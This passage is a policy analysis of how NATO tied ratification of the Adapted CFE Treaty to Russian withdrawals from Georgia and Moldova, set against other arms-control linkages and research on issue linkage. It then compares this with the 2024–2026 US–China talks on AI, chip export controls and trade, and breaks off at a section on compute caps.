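| Treaty and condition | Closeness of subject | Clarity of the test | Control over the outcome | What happened to the limits |
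|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I: Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan join the NPT | Very close: some of the same warheads | High on the NPT | Each country could join by its own decision; Ukraine wanted payment and assurances | In force from 5 December 1994 |
| START II: the US ratifies the 1997 agreements | Close: defences affect how many missiles a country needs | High: the law named each agreement | Low: Clinton needed two-thirds of the Senate | Never in force |
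| SALT II: Carter delays the vote over Afghanistan | Distant | None stated | Moscow could withdraw its troops but not secure the Senate's approval | Never in force; largely observed until 1986 |
| INF: the US accepts limits on missile defence | Close for strategic arms, weaker for missiles in Europe | Mixed: a fixed number of years, but a dispute over "laboratory" | Reagan could accept but refused | Signed in December 1987, after Gorbachev dropped the condition |

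Russia's START II law set a clear condition on a related subject, but that was not enough, because Clinton could not get the Senate votes to meet it, although he wanted to. Ukraine's parliament was reluctant too, but other governments offered it enough to change its mind. NATO's condition on the Adapted Treaty also concerned a related subject. Russia had more control over meeting it than Clinton had over the Senate, but the condition was much less clear than the one in Russia's START II law.

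## Did the condition destroy the revised limits?

NATO's condition was in place for almost all the years in which the Adapted Treaty could have taken effect, but this does not prove that it stopped the treaty. In the same years, Russia's demands grew, the United States lost interest in arms treaties, and Russia's relations with the West worsened. Officials and researchers have used each of these developments to explain the treaty's failure, and each explanation predicts something different.

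| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| The condition itself | NATO states had no other serious objection, and Russia would have been satisfied if they had ratified |
| Russia's fading interest | Russia asked for more than ratification and passed up offers that could have led to it |
| American reluctance, with the condition as cover | Washington did little to help Russia meet the condition, or found a new one when Russia met the old |
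| A general breakdown in relations | The treaty advanced when relations were good, and other arms treaties failed when it did |

### The condition itself

Kühn blames the condition most directly, arguing that Congress took the treaty "hostage" to two local conflicts and to American aims in the former Soviet Union. Wolfgang Zellner, who headed the Hamburg research centre that published Kühn's paper, divides the blame in the Arms Control Association's *Can This Treaty Be Saved?* (2009). He calls NATO's enlargement one of the root causes of the crisis and says the condition "provided the occasion" for the crisis. He thinks NATO wrongly assumed that Russia wanted the treaty badly enough to help settle the conflicts in Georgia and Moldova.

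The record from 2002 to 2004 supports them. Russia was back within the flank limits, had removed its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova and had given up the Vaziani base in Georgia. Relations were unusually good, and Dunay called the period since late 2001 a "honeymoon". Russia was still asking for the treaty as signed, and ratified it in 2004. The NATO states' only declared objection was that Russia had not finished withdrawing from Georgia and Moldova.

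But ratification by NATO would not have been enough while Georgia and Moldova also refused to ratify. The allies could have pressed both countries to ratify, but only by reversing their own policy. More trains carrying ammunition left Moldova in 2003 than in any other year, and they stopped in 2004, after the quarrel over the Kozak memorandum. This contradicts Kühn, who also suggests that Russia slowed the removal of ammunition in 2003 in response to NATO's Prague declaration.

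### Russia's fading interest

Mark Wilcox's dissertation, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy* (2020), draws on interviews with officials from both sides and wide reading in Russian sources. It compares Russia's decisions to sign in 1999, to ratify in 2004 and to suspend in 2007. In 1999 Russia's economy was weak, its army was struggling in Chechnya, and its government wanted an agreement to soften the effects of NATO's first enlargement. By 2007 Russia had oil money, had paid off its foreign debt and was investing in its army, and the generals had gained influence over policy while the Foreign Ministry had lost it. Wilcox thinks Russia's leaders "must have concluded" by 2006 that neither version of the treaty could shape Europe's military order. His wording shows that he inferred this and has no document recording such a decision.

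Russia's behaviour from 2007 fits this account well. At Vienna its chief negotiator, Antonov, said Russia was still committed to conventional arms control but "Europe has changed", according to the Hudson Institute. His demands went far beyond ratification. Russia then found the parallel actions package too vague, and in 2010 and 2011 it turned down talks that did not require it to withdraw first. But by then it had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which made it harder for Russia to accept any agreement on host-state consent, so this refusal is weak evidence of what it would have done in 2006.

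The suspension may have further reduced Russia's interest in limits. NATO's members kept observing their limits while Russia was free of its own, and Wilcox suggests that some Russian commanders were quite satisfied with this arrangement. In 2015 a senior Foreign Ministry official, Andrey Kelin, said that Russia would be ready to discuss limits only when it could do so "from a position of strength".

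NATO's enlargement at first made ratification more valuable to Russia. The Baltic states joined NATO in 2004, and Russia ratified the Adapted Treaty that year because only that treaty could bring them under limits. Russia seems to have lost interest later, as years passed and NATO did not ratify. So the condition probably caused some of the loss of interest that other writers treat as a separate explanation.

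American missile defence mattered less. Zellner says it was not decisive, since Putin's decree left it out. A former senior State Department official told Wilcox that in 2010 and 2011 the Russian delegation raised missile defence and NATO enlargement more as debating points than as serious issues. Russian officials give a different account, with Ulyanov blaming the "notorious" American negotiator and the Western terms on host-state consent and data-sharing.

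### American reluctance

In 2003 Dunay raised the possibility that one state, evidently the United States, had a "hidden agenda" of using the dispute to contain Russia in its traditional zone of influence while Russia was weak. Russian suspicions were broader. In December 2002 the Duma accused some NATO states, "especially the United States of America and Turkey", of artificially delaying ratification. The next month a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "some people do not like the adapted Treaty itself", and compared this to their dislike of the ABM Treaty.

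This suspicion had some basis. Republicans in Congress had long been hostile to arms control, and one of them, Gerald Solomon, had complained in 1996 of America's "slavish devotion" to it. When Russia met the condition on the flanks, the condition on withdrawal remained. American officials also never guaranteed that ratification would follow.

Their other actions are harder to explain if they wanted Russia to fail. The United States helped pay for removing weapons from both countries, and in 2002 it helped Russia get a later deadline for leaving Moldova. In 2007 it proposed that NATO states start ratifying before the withdrawals were complete. Its officials seem to have wanted the Russian troops out more than they wanted the treaty, which is also what Dunay's containment motive amounts to. If so, the condition was sincere. *Salvaging the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty Regime*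 (Witkowsky, Garnett and McCausland, 2010), a paper for the Brookings research institute, noted that by 2010 some people in Washington thought the treaty was losing its relevance and not worth much effort. Only a complete Russian withdrawal could have shown whether the Senate would have found another objection.

### A general breakdown in relations

Graef argues that the arms control agreements of the 1990s confirmed the military situation of that decade and allowed for gradual change towards an order that everyone, including Russia, could accept. The two sides never agreed on Russia's place in Europe, so these agreements lost their importance and governments could not reform them.

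This explains well why the 1990 Treaty collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It explains much less well why the Adapted Treaty made no progress with NATO in the years after 2001, when relations were good. Relations were far worse after the Georgian war, yet the United States and Russia, which were also negotiating over conventional forces, brought New START into effect in February 2011, three months before the conventional talks stopped.

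The condition best explains why the revised limits did not take effect between 2002 and 2006, when Russia wanted the treaty and NATO could have ratified it. After 2007, Russia's own demands and its gains in Georgia were bigger obstacles than the condition. By 2022, any treaty limiting Russian forces near Ukraine would almost certainly have failed.

### What research on linkage has found

Political scientists use "issue linkage" for negotiating and settling several issues together. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the economic logic in 1979. If one proposal benefits country A and hurts country B, and another does the reverse, each would fail alone, but both countries may gain from accepting the two together, and neither has to pay the other in cash. James Sebenius showed in 1983 that adding an issue can also destroy an agreement if it hurts one side more than the rest of the deal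 helps it, and that removing an issue can then rescue the deal.

The most direct test comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) studies European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. It includes failed negotiations as well as successful ones, because signed treaties alone cannot show what makes talks succeed. It uses matching to compare negotiations where a state offered trade concessions with similar negotiations where nobody did. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that such an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Matching can only allow for differences the researcher has measured, so part of this effect may come from states offering trade when they already expected to agree.

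In a second test, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examined whether linkage helps states keep their promises. It focused on buffer states, which lie between two countries that are fighting or have recently fought. These are a hard case because they are so easy to invade that other states are reluctant to defend them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often.

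Trade talks have produced similar results. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade. She argues that linking farming to other issues helps overcome domestic opposition because it gives more people a stake in the outcome. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, looks at cases where states care most about different issues, so each can give way on what matters less to it.

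But linkage does not remove a basic conflict of aims. According to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security, Poast found in a later book that alliance talks depend heavily on whether the parties' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives.

These findings apply better to the 1999 bargain than to NATO's later condition. Poast studied offers that made an agreement more attractive. At Istanbul, Russia similarly got more room for armoured vehicles on its flanks and a way to bring new NATO members under limits, and in return it promised withdrawals. NATO then withheld a benefit that Russia thought it had already earned, offered nothing extra, and required Russia to act first. The allies in Poast's study could lose trade they already had if they broke their promises, whereas Russia would receive the treaty's benefits only at the end and so had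 little to lose by stopping halfway.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how a demand can fail because it is too large. Let V be the value of the Adapted Treaty to Russia, C what Russia would lose by withdrawing from Georgia and Moldova, and p the chance that the treaty enters into force once Russia has withdrawn. Russia withdraws if p × V is greater than C.

Suppose ratification is worth 10 to Russia (V = 10), and Russia sees a 50% chance that NATO will ratify if Russia meets the condition (p = 0.5). Russia then expects to gain 5 by meeting it. Suppose also that Russia would lose 3 by leaving Georgia and 8 by leaving Moldova. If NATO asks Russia to leave only Georgia, the expected gain of 5 exceeds the loss of 3, so Russia leaves. If NATO asks it to leave both, the loss is 11, so Russia leaves neither. A firmer promise to ratify would not change this, because even certain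 ratification is worth only 10.

In practice p was well below 1, because Fried could not promise that the Senate or European parliaments would vote to ratify. If Russia put the chance of Senate approval at 0.7 and the chance that everyone else would then ratify at 0.7, p would be 0.49.

The table shows how high p has to be for each demand to work as the treaty's value changes.

| Value of the treaty to Russia (V) | Georgia alone (cost 3) | Moldova alone (cost 8) | Both (cost 11) |
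|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Above 0.21 | Above 0.57 | Above 0.79 |
| 10 | Above 0.30 | Above 0.80 | Never works |
| 6 | Above 0.50 | Never works | Never works |
| 4 | Above 0.75 | Never works | Never works |
| 2 | Never works | Never works | Never works |

If the chance of ratification, p, is 0.5, a demand limited to Georgia stops working once the treaty's value to Russia, V, falls to 6. NATO can offset some of the fall by making ratification more certain, but once V reaches 3, even guaranteed ratification isn't enough. A long wait therefore hurts the side withholding a benefit if that benefit is losing value. NATO made its most flexible offer in 2007, when Russia probably valued the treaty less than it had in 2002.

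The example omits a lot. It treats Russia as a single decision-maker, although its Foreign Ministry and its generals wanted different things. It also ignores any consequences Russia might face for staying.

### Can the condition take credit for the Georgian bases?

From December 2000 NATO asked Russia to withdraw from both Georgia and Moldova. Given the numbers above, we would expect Russia to have stayed in both, but it closed three Georgian bases. The example therefore doesn't prove that the condition worked in Georgia.

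Russia most likely left because staying had become worse for it than leaving. Suppose that Russia loses 3 by leaving, and that Georgia can make life at Batumi and Akhalkalaki difficult enough that Russia loses 4 by staying. Russia is then better off by 1 if it leaves, even if the treaty is worth nothing to it. This fits the timing of both the 2005 agreement and the early departure from Batumi.

Dunay noticed that before September 2001 Russia tended to move equipment out of Moldova just before large OSCE meetings. Three trainloads left on the eve of the Istanbul summit and another in time for the November 2000 ministerial meeting. He concluded that Russia did not want to be seen as openly breaking its commitments. A public promise with a date can create this kind of pressure whether or not anyone withholds ratification.

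So the condition deserves some credit for Vaziani and little for the two bases that Russia left in 2007.

### Would the Senate have ratified without the withdrawals?

The condition probably did not destroy the revised limits while Helms chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, as he did until 2001, because the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty anyway. Kühn thinks sending it to the Senate in Clinton's last year would have been "a forlorn hope".

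The prospects after that are less clear. Helms left the Senate in January 2003, and two months later it approved Bush and Putin's treaty on nuclear warheads by 95 votes to 0, so senators were willing to approve an arms treaty with Russia. But that treaty did not affect Georgia or Moldova, and the Senate's 1997 conditions were still in force. Bush never tried to bypass the Senate or persuade Congress to drop the Istanbul commitments, and Kühn wrote in 2009 that any government wanting to revive the CFE treaty would have to do one or the other.

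The European allies could have ratified on their own. This would not have brought the treaty into force, but it would have weakened Russia's complaint that all of NATO was breaking its word. The German government warned in its 2002 disarmament report, which Zellner quotes, that demanding Russia first leave Georgia and Moldova would make ratification depend on "some issues of rather less importance".

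Without the Russian promises there might have been no treaty to ratify. Peter Perenyi represented the Pentagon on American delegations dealing with the treaty until 2009. In *Key CFE Obstacles Are Not "Subregional"*, a letter replying to Zellner, he says that the parties would never have signed if Russia had not first made its agreements with Georgia and Moldova. Wilcox also thinks this likely. He found one dissenting account, by a group of Moscow academics who wrote that the commitments appeared by accident during the summit. The parties' decision of March 1999 contradicts that account, because it already provided for the withdrawals.

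### Would the limits have restrained Russia?

In 2008 Russia could have fought Georgia while respecting every ceiling in the Adapted Treaty. Russia's flank limit was 1,300 tanks, and Georgia's total ceiling was 220. Inspections might have given some warning of the invasion. Pavel Felgengauer, a Russian military analyst quoted by Wilcox, noted that Russia ended this "permanent monitoring" less than nine months before it invaded. He believed that Russia's generals were preparing to use force to dominate the region and that the treaty "was definitely in the way".

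Russia seized Crimea in 2014 mainly with infantry and special forces, which the treaty did not count. It then massed troops along the rest of Ukraine's border. According to The National Interest's *Remember the CFE Treaty?* (2014), the Pentagon cancelled congressional testimony by NATO's commander and sent him back to Europe because of the "lack of transparency" in Russia's actions. Another Russian analyst, Aleksandr Golts, thought leaving the treaty had let Russia concentrate its forces secretly. More inspections would have helped, but Western governments saw the build-up and still did not prevent the war in eastern Ukraine.

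In 2015 Russia announced two large new army formations in its west and was building bases in the Belgorod and Voronezh regions, near Ukraine. One was to hold more than 1,300 armoured vehicles. Wilcox thinks this might have pushed Russia to the treaty's limits. But both regions were outside the flank areas, so only Russia's overall ceiling would have applied, and in 2007 Russia had not been using its full quotas. The treaty would also have required Russia to declare the new units and let NATO inspectors see its latest tanks, which its commanders would have disliked more than the limits on numbers.

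Even if the adapted treaty had been in force, Russia would probably not have kept to it before invading Ukraine in 2022. Graef records that in January of that year, a month before the invasion, Russia told the other OSCE states that it would not take part in the annual exchange of military data under the Vienna Document, whose rules were weaker than the treaty's. But a formal withdrawal from the treaty would have required 150 days' notice, and either that notice or a breach would have been an early warning.

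The limits might have done more good in the South Caucasus. Zellner expected the Adapted Treaty to help prevent an arms race between Armenia and Azerbaijan, whose ceilings were equal. But Azerbaijan was already exceeding its tank limit under the 1990 Treaty, and nobody had made it stop.

### The case for the condition

Dropping the condition would have done harm, mostly to Georgia and Moldova. At the 2006 review conference, Russia circulated a draft decision, quoted in the Eurasia Daily Monitor, which stated that the remaining commitments had "no direct relevance to the CFE Treaty" and depended on settling the conflicts in the countries concerned. If NATO had accepted this, Russia could have kept its troops in place until the conflicts were settled, and it had considerable influence over when that would happen.

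Dunay warned that if everyone except Georgia and Moldova ratified, those two would be the only countries holding up a European treaty, and the pressure would shift from Russia to two much weaker states. He still favoured early ratification, because it would take years to complete and NATO could keep up "gentle pressure" on Russia in the meantime.

Ratifying the treaty before Russia withdrew would also have been unfair to Georgia and Moldova. It would have brought Russia's higher flank limit into force without the withdrawals agreed alongside it, rewarding Russia for keeping only part of the bargain while its troops remained in the two countries. Both asked NATO to keep the condition, and their view should count for a lot.

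Perenyi also warned in 2009 that Russia could use its success in Abkhazia and South Ossetia as a precedent, encouraging separatism around its borders to restore its influence, and that Ukraine was "vulnerable to similar tactics". Russia did this in eastern Ukraine five years later. NATO had kept its condition throughout, but it had not deterred Russia.

The main weakness of the case is that withholding ratification put pressure on Russia only while Russia wanted the treaty. During those years, NATO did not offer Russia a clear list of steps and a firm promise in return. Georgia and Moldova also lost inspections and data on nearby Russian forces. Zellner wrote that political leaders would have to decide whether Georgia was "important enough to block a pan-European arms control agreement".

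### Was the demand unrelated to the treaty?

Zellner treats the Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova as part of local disputes that arms control cannot fix. He treats the need for the host state's support as a political consideration. Perenyi answers that host-state consent is "integral" to both versions of the treaty and is the real basis for the condition, which he calls "neither artificial nor an afterthought". He says NATO made the condition a public issue only in 2002 because Russia's delays took time to become a crisis. NATO's ministers had in fact raised it publicly in December 2000, which helps his argument.

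Zellner's best counterexample is Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that Armenian forces then held. It contained hundreds of treaty-limited weapons that neither government declared, and no NATO state made their removal a condition of ratifying. Perenyi replies that Russia was a major party whose violation had wider consequences. This explains why NATO cared more about Russia, but it also implies that the allies enforced the principle selectively.

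The consent principle did not depend on the treaty. Dunay traces it to state sovereignty and quotes a Russian expert who admitted that it would be difficult to disagree with it even without a treaty. Moldova could demand that Russian soldiers leave regardless of what happened to the limits on tanks. But by writing the principle into an arms agreement, the thirty parties made it a concern of them all.

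NATO's demand was more closely related to the treaty for some Russian forces than for others. The treaty counted tanks and armoured vehicles. It covered soldiers without such weapons only on the broader American reading, and it did not cover ammunition. Russia removed the tanks first, so NATO's remaining demands in Moldova concerned the soldiers and ammunition, which the treaty covered least. Calling the whole condition unrelated to the treaty is therefore wrong, though the description is close to fair for the ammunition depot at Cobasna.

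Dunay reached much the same view in 2003. He thought that the conflict in Transnistria no longer justified holding up ratification, but that Georgia could not be separated from the treaty. NATO could have narrowed its condition to Georgia then, but Russia would still have had to give up Gudauta, which it has kept to this day.

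## Chips, trade and Taiwan in the US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

The United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024, while also disputing tariffs, Taiwan and American limits on chip exports. Either could refuse to discuss AI until the other gave way on one of these disputes, though neither could withhold ratification, as NATO members did, because the two countries are not negotiating a treaty.

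Such a condition is easy to confuse with looser connections between issues. Governments may announce agreements on several subjects at one summit without making any of them depend on the others. They may also trade concessions, each giving way on one subject to gain something on another.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also describe a mismatch, in which the discussion veered into politics and trade. All three writers work in the United States,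 and none quotes a Chinese participant.

According to Singer, the United States rejected an exchange of chips for safety commitments in 2024. But later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of this statement, and that each already thought the policy wise and would have followed it whatever the other did.

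### The agreement to talk again

No official AI talks followed for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the restart to the American company Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant to keep such models away from "nonstate actors".

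At the same summit China agreed to buy American farm products and Boeing jets, and the two sides created a Board of Trade to oversee trade in non-sensitive goods, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

Relations over AI then worsened. A strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI started an argument in Washington over whether Chinese firms had copied the abilities of American models, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

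The two sides still held their first AI session in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations in the United States. This put AI safety in the same forum where they negotiate tariffs. China's commerce ministry said the session took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who speaks for the United States on trade with China, also worked on the AI channel at these meetings.

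### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. Item 5 covers trade, including an arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. In item 7, the two sides establish an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Nothing in the list makes the AI dialogue and the tariff cuts conditional on each other.

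ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China as saying the two governments' next AI meeting would take place "in November 2026" and the White House as saying "by November 2026". The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

Neither side had promised much. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the new channel, or what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

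Chinese negotiators had more specific plans for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary. The two sides would try to define what counts as a major risk, and would discuss which incidents each had to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to another department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*).

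### Shenzhen and the chip rule

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips they use to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

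The timing may have had more to do with Congress than with China. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House had already passed a bill on remote access and that some senators wanted Congress to review licences for selling advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening chip controls while he promoted the AI dialogue.

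China protested on 17 November. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in these reports.

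Trump and Xi met for an hour two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He insisted that competition over AI would not affect this understanding, but gave no details of any agreement on trade.

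The fate of the AI dialogue is less clear. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for that month. By 5 December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. If it did not, the chip rule is a possible reason, but China had already been unable or unwilling to name a date five weeks before the rule appeared.

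Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Talks suspended over Taiwan

China has broken off talks on other subjects because of Taiwan before. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended its climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues with the United States. Earlier crises, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, also led to major cuts in contact.

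The climate talks had nothing to do with Taiwan, and Pelosi could not undo her visit, so the United States had no obvious way to restart the talks. In this respect, the suspensions resemble Carter's decision on SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan more than NATO's demand for withdrawals, which Russia could at least try to meet.

The incident channel could fail in the same way. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on the two countries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline would go unused in a politically sensitive incident, which may be when the two governments need it most.

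China's list of September results does not mention Taiwan. Neither does the White House's account of the May summit, although Taiwan reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. Leaving Taiwan out of the documents does little to protect the AI dialogue, because China did not need a clause in any agreement to suspend the talks in 2022.

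### Side by side, traded or conditional?

| Date | Issues | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Taiwan; military, police and climate talks | China suspended the talks in response to a visit |
| May 2024 | AI risks; chip controls | China sought a change in the controls, and the United States refused a trade |
| October 2025 | Tariffs; rare earths | Both sides eased restrictions in one truce |
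| May 2026 | AI talks; farm and aircraft purchases | Announced side by side |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue; tariff cuts | Negotiated in the same round and announced side by side |
| November 2026 | Chip rule; AI dialogue | China threatened countermeasures but set no public condition on the dialogue |

The clearest exchange of concessions was economic. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many electronic products, in response to American tariffs. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year tariff truce and to suspend the rare earth controls. Either side could restore its restrictions if the other cheated.

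No published text records a similar exchange involving AI safety. The two sides could have made one privately, since they discussed AI and tariffs in the same round of talks. But if the United States had traded chips for safety, it would have loosened its chip controls, and in November it tightened them. It had approved limited sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, but that was four months before the two leaders agreed to hold AI talks, so the approval was probably not given in exchange for the talks.

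Neither government has publicly made the AI dialogue conditional on chips, trade or Taiwan. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman criticised "closed" groups of countries but said only that the two sides were in contact about the meeting (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). In September, another spokesman had called the dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

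China could still base a condition on its commerce ministry's complaint that the chip rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state". The September list does not mention chip controls, but China could argue that the list's eight items formed a package and that the United States had violated the spirit of it. NATO and Russia had a similar dispute over the Istanbul promises, which the parties had recorded together without saying how they were connected.

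### The "chips for safety" debate

Singer opposes any deal in which the United States eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He wants narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. Each side could share how it organises attempts to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data.

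MacCarthy and Schonander agree that export controls should stay out of the talks. They likewise think the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify. They prefer "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is sensible. NATO used the word differently in 2007, for steps that each side would take only if the other did too.

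Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants to combine AI talks with tighter chip controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, he thinks China sees the talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He argues that a larger American lead would let the United States develop the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. McGuire would tighten the controls whatever China did about safety, whereas NATO made ratification conditional on Russia's withdrawal from Georgia and Moldova. He also thinks the talks should not cover export controls.

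Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. It argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products quickly and would spend less time on safety. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from the controls.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, objects that Anthropic does not explain how safety talks would survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls. He adds that publicly attributing China's progress in AI to illicit copying, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He argues that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI, so the United States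 should treat them as negotiable. His proposal is the closest to the trade offers that Poast studied in alliance negotiations.

A bargain like Mallaby's would be hard to enforce. Once the chips were delivered, China could stop honouring its safety commitment, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the United States could not take the chips back. Kimmel points to a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to help their own companies by hacking to steal trade secrets. It was short-lived, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

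The chips the United States is willing to sell may also be worth less to China than before. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China would concede much only for better chips, and the senators who want to review licences would probably resist selling those. An American president might then be unable to deliver what he had offered, just as Clinton could not deliver the agreements that Russia wanted before START II took effect.

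Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks for less than the Chinese delegation did in Geneva. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue", but does not call for the United States to lift its existing controls first. This advice is not an official demand, and the chip rule went against it ten weeks later. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of it.

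In 2026, China kept talking while the United States threatened sanctions and tightened its controls, which supports McGuire on one point. But the talks have so far required little of China beyond exchanging views and setting up a communication channel. Triolo and Xiao are concerned with detailed technical cooperation, which requires more trust. The two governments have not got far enough to show whether such cooperation could survive new restrictions.

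### What former negotiators think is possible

Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel published a poll of thirteen people on which subjects the AI dialogue could usefully cover. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks between experts. Each person gave twelve topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress and one for how important the topic was for reducing serious risks.

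Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they differed over whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress:

- nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement;
- using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, whose code anyone can use.

The AI safety group was more optimistic than the former officials about nearly every topic. The officials may have learned from failed talks, or they may underestimate what technical experts could agree on.

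Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and importance: AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The ranking is fragile because there were so few participants. If one of the seven officials had scored a topic 4 instead of 2, the officials' average for it would have risen by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale. Kimmel recruited participants through professional contacts and their referrals, and none of the officials were from the Chinese side.

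Xiao's proposals give the ranking some support from China. Xiao also considers misuse by non-state actors, particularly AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, the most promising place to begin. Both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists and criminals whatever happens to chip exports, so neither needs a concession in return for discussing them. For the incident channel, Xiao would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where the two sides already discuss them. But in September the two governments held their AI session within those talks, which makes the subjects harder to keep separate.

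## Conditions in a treaty that caps AI computing power

Researchers have proposed compute caps, though the United States and China are not negotiating one. Three of the proposals differ on how a cap would start, who could change it and how it would end.

### What the proposals contain

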